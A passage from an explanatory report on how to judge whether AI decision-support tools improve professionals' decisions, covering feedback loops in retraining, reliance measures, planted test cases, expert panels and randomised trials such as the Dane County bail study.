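3. The next model learns from these answers, including the shift that the first model caused.
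4. Professionals find less to disagree with in the next model, so measured agreement rises.

In an invented example, 30 per cent of the cells in a set of tissue samples are tumour cells. Pathologists working alone estimate 20 per cent on average. When they see a model's estimate, they settle halfway between it and their own, and each new model reproduces their latest final estimates exactly. The table compares the results when the first model is accurate and when it is poor.

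| | Accurate start: model | Accurate start: final estimate | Poor start: model | Poor start: final estimate | Gap in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 30% | 25% | 10% | 15% | 5 points |
| Second model | 25% | 22.5% | 15% | 17.5% | 2.5 points |
| Third model | 22.5% | 21.3% | 17.5% | 18.8% | 1.3 points |

The gap between the model and the pathologists shrinks at the same rate in both cases, but the accurate model is getting worse while the poor one is getting better. Both are moving towards the pathologists' original error of 20 per cent. A manager who tracked only agreement would see the same progress with either model.

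Here the pathologists' own judgement stays at 20 per cent, and the models' estimates eventually move towards that figure. If the pathologists also learn from the models, as Vicente and Matute's participants did, the first model's influence is permanent. Suppose each model moves the pathologists' unaided estimate a quarter of the way towards its own. If the first model is the poor one, the pathologists and the models both end up at about 17 per cent, worse than the pathologists were before they had any model. If it is the accurate one, they end up at about 23 per cent, better than the pathologists alone but worse than the first model.

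In child protection, a model's scores would influence later models through other people's decisions. In Allegheny County, a high score can make investigation the default, and an investigation may uncover otherwise unrecorded grounds for a court to remove a child. A later model trained on such removals could then rate similar families as high risk, partly because the earlier model's scores had led to investigations. Families with low scores would have fewer records, whatever was happening at home.

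### The knapsack experiment

*A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration* (Sühr, Samadi and Farronato, 2024) examines what happens when each new model is trained on decisions people made with the help of the last one. Each new model will be better or worse than the last, depending on whether people improved the last model's answers or made them worse. The process settles at a stable point, where people's final answers are exactly as good as the model's. There may be several stable points of different quality, and the quality of the first model can determine which one an organisation reaches. Unless the organisation knows the right answers, it cannot tell whether it has settled at a good one.

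The researchers recruited 1,408 people and analysed the results of 1,289. Each person had ten puzzles, with three minutes for each. In each puzzle, they chose from 18 items of different weights and values to find the most valuable selection that a knapsack could carry. A computer can find the best answer, so the researchers could score each attempt as a percentage of the highest possible value.

People without a model averaged about 91 per cent. Others saw suggestions from one of six models, which averaged between 72 and 92 per cent on their own. People with the worst model scored 89.4 per cent, far better than its suggestions. This was slightly below the score of people with no model, but the difference could be due to chance. People with the best model scored 92.6 per cent, which was not clearly better than the model alone.

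Sühr and colleagues infer that a company could start with the worst of these models, retrain it repeatedly on people's answers, and reach about 92 per cent. A weak first model is therefore less of a concern, because people corrected most of the models' faults. But 92 per cent is still well short of 100, and only slightly above what people achieved without a model.

Performance would also stabilise below what the same people and models could have achieved together. People sometimes submitted their own selection even though the screen showed that the model's was worth more. Always submitting the better one would have raised the stable point. Paying people more for good answers made no difference, at least among those working without a model.

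The 92 per cent figure is an extrapolation, because the researchers never ran a loop in which people worked with a model trained on earlier participants' answers. They used the best solutions to train all six models that participants saw, and models that learn from people might make mistakes that people find harder to notice. Mistakes in knapsack puzzles are also unusually easy for people to correct, since anyone can compare two selections by their total value. A social worker cannot compare two judgements about a family in that way, so a loop in child protection could settle at a much worse level of performance.

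Organisations can weaken the loop by training models on answers that do not depend on the previous model. Sühr and colleagues suggest following patients up, asking outside experts to confirm diagnoses, or at least using only cases where there is good reason to trust the decision. The last option needs care, since professionals may have felt sure of a decision only because the model agreed with them.

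### When a model teaches its users

A good model can also leave people better at working alone. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) compared three doctors who had learned colonoscopy with AI software and three who had learned without it. In their first 1,000 examinations after training, all done without AI, the AI-trained doctors found adenomas in 35.5 per cent of patients and the others in 30.3 per cent. The AI-trained doctors also seem to have spent about a minute longer inspecting the bowel, though inspection times were missing for 38 per cent of patients.

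The study covers 6,000 patients but only six doctors, who were not randomly assigned to their training. One or two unusually careful doctors in the first group could account for the difference. The Norwegian trial, which compared doctors with themselves, found no lasting gain among less experienced staff. However, those staff had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial began and may already have formed their habits.

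Still, this software might teach more than a model that solves puzzles or writes code, because it points to something the trainee can see, and the trainee then has to examine the growth and decide what to do about it. Orzeszko and colleagues suggest that frequent alerts during training build a habit of thorough inspection. In the other experiments, the people who learned least could get an answer without working out how to reach it. Users are therefore more likely to learn from a model if they still do the task themselves and can see what it detected. What they learn from it also has to be correct, since Vicente and Matute's participants learned a mistake just as readily.

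People can learn from a model without meaning to. SickKids' *Exposure to AI models may improve clinical efficiency and care* describes a clinician at the Canadian children's hospital who treated children with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney. The hospital was running an AI model in a silent trial, so its output played no part in the children's care. The clinician still began to predict what the model would conclude, and over three years sent 58 per cent of these children for an invasive scan, down from 80 per cent. This was an improvement only if the children who went without a scan did not need one. The clinician's learning also complicates the trial, because researchers who later compared the model with this clinician's decisions would be comparing it partly with itself.

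## How to tell whether a model helps before outcomes are known

Hospitals, courts and agencies have to decide whether to keep a model long before they know how most of its cases turned out, and they may never find out about some of them. They can still collect useful evidence in the meantime, although the easiest evidence to collect is the least reliable.

### Satisfaction, agreement and self-reports

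Staff satisfaction is weak evidence that a model helps, because people can dislike arrangements that protect them from mistakes, as participants did in Buçinca and colleagues' study. Frequent agreement with the model is also weak evidence, because it can mean that the model is good, that staff have stopped checking it, or that it learned from their past decisions and repeats their mistakes.

People can misjudge whether a model helps or hinders them. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) asked 16 software developers to list 246 real tasks on projects they had worked on for five years on average. The developers forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and the researchers then randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid its use. The developers expected AI to shorten the work by 24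 per cent and afterwards believed it had shortened it by 20 per cent, but it had lengthened it by 19 per cent. Outside experts in economics and machine learning had also predicted that the work would take much less time with AI.

These developers had better feedback than most professionals. They recorded their time on every task and could see whether their code worked, but they never saw how long the same task would have taken the other way. A social worker who is asked whether a risk score helps lacks that comparison too, and rarely learns how a case turned out.

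The trial's result is now largely out of date as a measure of AI, because the tools have improved so much. METR, the nonprofit that ran it, began a second trial in August 2025. Ten of the original developers now took 18 per cent less time with AI (confidence interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more), and 47 new ones took 4 per cent less (from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more). But METR (2026) considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and between 30 and 50 per cent of participants held back tasks for the same reason. One participant completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier.

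Self-reported gains from AI have grown as the tools have improved. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The typical respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but reported that the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times as high, depending on the wording of the question. Speed can increase more than value because people use AI for tasks that would not otherwise have been worth doing, such as making an elaborate data display that nobody needs. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group.

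The same gap appeared at the AI company Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR estimated the company was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had before October 2025, mostly because of AI. In informal polls, staff had put their own speed-up as high as 12 times. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals does not speed up a whole company by the same amount. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take the estimate largely on trust.

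METR has since tried a design that gives every participant an AI model, so nobody has a reason to refuse. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned people one of two models and gave them all eight hours for the same programming task. People with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with the older one, Opus 4.6, achieved in eight. A hospital whose doctors will no longer work without AI could compare two versions in this way, but it would not learn whether either was better than no AI.

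### What measures of reliance leave out

Researchers often measure how far people follow a model, which they can do without knowing the right answers. For numerical estimates, they use the weight of advice, which is 0 for someone who ignores the model's figure, 0.5 for someone who moves halfway towards it and 1 for someone who adopts it.

Suppose the true figure is 60 and a professional first estimates 40. If the model's estimate is 60 and the professional moves to 50, the weight is 0.5 and the error falls from 20 to 10. If the model's estimate is 20 and the professional moves to 30, the weight is still 0.5, but the error rises from 20 to 30.

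For choices between fixed answers, the usual measure is the switching rate, the share of disagreements in which the person changes to the model's answer. In the earlier example of a hundred cases, the professional and the model disagreed on 25, and the model was right on 15 of those. The table shows two professionals who each switch on 15 of the 25.

| | First professional | Second professional |
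|---|---|---|
| Switches where the model is right (15 cases) | 15 | 5 |
| Switches where the model is wrong (10 cases) | 0 | 10 |
| Rate of switching | 60% | 60% |
| Final score out of 100 | 90 | 70 |

The first professional makes the best possible use of the model, while the second would do better to ignore it. A manager who saw only how often each one switched could not tell them apart.

Splitting the rate into two measures helps. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) describes one for cases where the person starts out wrong and the model is right, and another for cases where the person starts out right and the model is wrong. The first professional would score perfectly on both, but sorting cases this way requires knowing the right answers.

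### Relying too much, or on the wrong cases

Even when the right answers are known, counting people's mistakes can suggest the wrong remedy. People with a model often do better than people alone but worse than the model alone, which suggests they should have followed it more. Yet error counts often show that most mistakes came from accepting wrong advice, which suggests they should have followed it less. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) resolve this contradiction in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* by separating how often people follow a model from how well they choose when to follow it.

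The method compares people with an ideal decision maker who sees the case, the person's first answer and the model's answer. This decision maker doesn't know the outcome but knows how likely each answer is to be right, and always picks the likelier one. Suppose the 25 disagreements in the example fall into three kinds that anyone can recognise from the file.

| Kind of case | Disagreements | Model right | Professional right |
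|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Borderline | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Unusual history | 10 | 3 | 7 |

The ideal decision maker follows the model on routine and borderline cases and the professional on unusual ones. This settles 9 + 3 + 7 = 19 disagreements correctly, for a score of 84, which Guo and colleagues call the benchmark. Reaching 90 would require knowing the answers in advance. Their baseline is the score of the better of the two alone, here the model's 80, so combining the model and the professional could add at most four points.

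Now suppose a real professional switches to the model's answer in ten of the 25 disagreements, chosen at random. On average, this settles 12 correctly, for a score of 77. Someone who could switch only ten times would do best to switch on all the routine cases, for a score of 83. The seven points between 84 and 77 therefore have two parts:

- reliance loss = benchmark − best score at the person's own rate of switching = 84 − 83 = 1
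- discrimination loss = best score at that rate − actual score = 83 − 77 = 6

(Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the most that combining could add, so that they can compare experiments.)

This professional follows the model too rarely, since the ideal rate is 15 in 25. But if a course persuaded them to switch 15 times, still choosing the cases at random, their score would rise only from 77 to 78. Learning to recognise the unusual cases would help much more.

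Guo and colleagues applied the method to three published experiments. In one, people answered questions from a law school admission test with help from a model about as accurate as they were. The original researchers had suspected that explanations made people rely on the model too much. They did, but this lowered their performance very little, and most of their loss came from following the model on the wrong questions. In another experiment, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The model was so much better at this that even an ideal decision maker would have gained little by adding people's answers to the model's, so the experiment had little chance of showing that people and the model did better together than either did alone, however sensibly people behaved.

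The law-test result may also hold for professionals, since the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study gave the model too little weight and also counted the same evidence twice. If it does, the dispute over whether professionals follow or override models too readily is about the smaller of the two losses.

The benchmark is hard to calculate when every case is different. If researchers treat each case as unique, their ideal decision maker benefits from hindsight and scores too high, but if they group similar cases, it ignores useful details and scores too low. Guo and colleagues calculate both scores. The method also assumes that people form an opinion before they see the model's, and it needs a set of cases with known answers.

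### Planting cases with known answers

An employer can test whether a model helps by mixing old cases, whose answers it already knows, into the normal flow of work. Airports do something similar when they insert images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags. Staff do not know which cases are planted, so they give them their usual attention. If software shows the model's output on a random half of the planted cases, the employer can compare staff accuracy with and without it.

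The comparison is valid if the planted cases resemble the cases that matter and staff cannot recognise them. The first condition often fails, because old scans with known answers include few illnesses that nobody suspected. The model must also not have been trained on the planted cases, or it will perform better on them than on new ones. If a hospital plants many scans that show cancer, its radiologists may start to expect cancer more often.

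Planting enough cases to detect a small improvement is expensive. If staff get 75 per cent right without the model and 80 per cent with it, a test with 100 planted cases in each group has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, far too wide to detect the five-point difference. With 1,000 cases in each group, the margin is just under four points.

The method suits work that arrives as a file or an image, but it is poorly suited to child protection, because a team would look up the family and might send an investigator to a home where nothing had been reported for years.

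Planted cases could also test whether people do poorly with models because they lack feedback. An employer could give a random half of its staff the right answer soon after they decide each planted case, and see whether those staff get better at using the model. Little research has addressed this question. In a wider survey that Berger and colleagues cite, only six of 124 studies gave any feedback.

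### When the right answer is an expert's opinion

When nobody knows the answer, an employer can ask a panel of experts to judge a sample of cases. The panel should not see the model's output or the original decision, because either could influence its verdict. The employer should also withhold notes that staff wrote after consulting the model, which are easier to overlook.

This method assumes that the panel is right more often than the people it grades, and that it does not share their mistakes or the model's. If three experts each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 75 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, their majority verdict is right 84 per cent of the time. A perfect model would agree with the panel on only 84 per cent of cases. A model that had learned to imitate experts like these, including their mistakes, could agree with the panel on 90 per cent and appear better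 than the perfect one.

For *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (2021), Sarah Lebovitz, Natalia Levina and Hila Lifshitz-Assaf observed managers at a large American hospital evaluating five AI tools. Every tool had a high accuracy score, measured against answers from qualified experts, but none met the managers' expectations when the hospital tried it. To find out why, the managers began to ask how certain the experts' answers had been.

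Lebovitz and colleagues distinguish between experts' "know-what", the answers they give, and their "know-how", the way they handle doubt in practice. A radiologist who is unsure about a scan can compare it with an older one, read the patient's notes or call the doctor who ordered it. An expert who labels images for a training set may have to answer without doing any of this. A model trained on those labels learns the answers but not how unsure the experts were about them, and testing it against more labels of the same kind will not reveal this problem.

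One hospital's experience with five tools cannot show how common this is, and a tool can perform worse than expected for other reasons, such as a different mix of patients. But the study gives buyers good questions to ask: who supplied the answers, what information those people had, and how often they disagreed. An evaluator can also let panel members use everything they would use at work, and report contested cases separately.

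A panel's disagreement can also be about values. Two social workers may agree on every fact about a home and still disagree about whether it is neglect. More data would not settle that, so the agency has to decide which standard staff should apply before it can measure whether a model helps them meet it.

### Early signs and outside records

Some results arrive sooner than the one that matters. For example, a college could look at first-year grades instead of waiting for graduation. An early indicator is useful if a change in it reliably leads to a change in the final outcome, but people often assume that it does without checking.

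A company that measures only lines of code can overestimate how much AI helps. TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* describes recent research by Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard, who found that developers with AI produced 30 per cent more code, but the amount of finished software did not rise significantly. Colleagues still had to review the code, and the average review took about ten and a half days, up from seven.

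An independently recorded outcome is one that somebody outside the decision writes down, as hospitals did in the Colorado child protection trial. Staff who use the model then have no direct influence over the record, but it still has to reflect what matters. Grimon and Mills offer some evidence that their index of harm did. More than half of the children with hospital-confirmed maltreatment were in its worst one per cent. The index therefore picked out extreme cases well, but this is weaker evidence that it captured milder neglect.

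Outside records can also change for reasons unrelated to the model. If a hospital opens a new clinic, it may record more injuries without more children being hurt. An employer that compares records from before and after introducing a model can mistake such a change for the model's effect.

### Letting chance decide who sees the output

Random assignment deals with that problem, because a new clinic would affect both groups equally. No one has to decide which individual judgements were right. If the cases where staff saw the output turn out better on average, the output probably helped.

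Comparing cases where the model's output is shown with cases where it is hidden assumes that seeing the output in one case does not affect decisions in others. The model looks less useful than it is if doctors apply what they learned from it when its output is hidden, and more useful than it is if using it has made them less attentive in those cases, as suspected in the Polish colonoscopy study. Employers can avoid both errors by assigning whole teams, rather than individual cases, to work with or without the model, but they then need many more teams. Staff also have to accept the assignment, which was the difficulty in METR's second trial.

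Even in a randomised trial, the decision determines which outcomes can be observed. A judge who sets bail never learns how the defendant would have behaved without it. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) show how to compare judges with and without a model despite this gap.

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to require cash bail. Software called the Public Safety Assessment scores the arrested person's risk from their age and criminal history, and a formula turns the scores into a recommendation. In a trial, researchers showed the judge the scores and recommendation in a random half of hearings. They count a decision as wrong if the judge requires no cash bail and the person then misbehaves, or if the judge requires it from someone who would have behaved without it. The court's records reveal only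 the first kind of error.

Because people were assigned to the two groups at random, about the same share of each group would have behaved well without cash bail. The records show which of these people went without it and behaved well, but not which had to pay it unnecessarily. If the recorded share is lower in one group, the share who paid unnecessarily must be higher by about the same amount.

| | Judge alone | Judge with model |
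|---|---|---|
| No cash bail, behaved well | 600 | 570 |
| No cash bail, misbehaved | 180 | 160 |
| Cash bail | 220 | 270 |

With the model, 30 fewer people went without cash bail and behaved, so 30 more must have faced it unnecessarily. The judge also imposed cash bail on 20 more people who would have misbehaved without it, which avoided 20 errors. The judge therefore made ten more errors per 1,000 with the model than without it. Calculating this difference doesn't require knowing how many errors the judge made in total.

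Whether the model did harm also depends on how bad each error is. If c is the cost of one unnecessary bail decision compared with one case of misconduct, the change in total cost is:

change = −20 + 30c

The model helps if c is less than two-thirds and does harm if c is greater. A court that has not decided how to weigh the two errors cannot tell whether the model improved its decisions.

### A model that never decided a case

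The software never decided cases alone in Dane County, so the researchers could only estimate a range for how well it would have done. Cases where the judge and the software agree don't affect the comparison, because both are right or both are wrong. The two disagreed in 284 of the 943 hearings where the judge was not shown the recommendation. In 195 of these, the judge did not require cash bail although the software would have recommended it, and the records show how those people behaved. In the other 89, the judge required cash bail and the software would not have recommended it.

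Nobody knows how those 89 people would have behaved without it. The judge compares best with the software if all of them would have misbehaved, and worst if none would have. The true difference lies between the results of these two assumptions. The researchers narrow this range using the other half of the trial and what they know about each person. The range is narrow when such cases are rare, so the method works best where people and models mostly agree.

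The interim data covered 1,891 first arrests. Judges who saw the recommendation agreed with it about 5.6 percentage points more often, but they did not make significantly fewer errors, whether the researchers counted missed court dates, new arrests or new violent arrests. Following the software automatically would have led to substantially more unnecessary cash bail.

For new arrests, Ben-Michael and colleagues conclude that the judge was clearly better than the software if one unnecessary bail decision is at least 1.78 times as bad as one missed arrest. Below that ratio, the data do not show which was better. Their general claim that the software was less accurate than the judge is therefore better supported for unnecessary bail than for errors overall. They found the same harshness in Llama 3, a language model now several generations old, when they gave it the same facts about each person.

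Angelova and colleagues estimated that 90 per cent of judges in another city did worse than an algorithm when both released the same share of defendants. Ben-Michael and colleagues instead tested recommendations that were harsher than the judge's decisions, which may explain why their results seem to contradict that estimate. An algorithm can rank people well and still make bad recommendations if its cut-off is too low. Dane County's scores may also have been worse, and Grimon and Mills point out that an earlier analysis of the trial's data covered only one judge.

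The trial's final results suggest another explanation. In *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) report that decisions moved modestly towards the recommendations. Among people with a score of 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new arrest, the share who avoided cash bail fell from 58 to 45 per cent. But 28 per cent of people were arrested again when the recommendation was available, compared with 27 per cent when it was not, and missed court dates, days in jail and racial fairness did not change significantly. The change in decisions would therefore have been a misleading early sign of success.

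Griffin and colleagues think the scores distinguished poorly between high and low risk, and that cash bail did little to change behaviour. They estimate that only about 5 per cent of arrested people would have misbehaved without cash bail but not with it. Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of a correct decision ignores whether bail changes behaviour. It counts cash bail as correct for anyone who would misbehave without it, even someone who would also misbehave with it. With better scores, judges could therefore have made many more "correct" decisions and prevented almost no crime. An evaluator needs to find out whether a decision affects the outcome before testing whether a model improves that decision.
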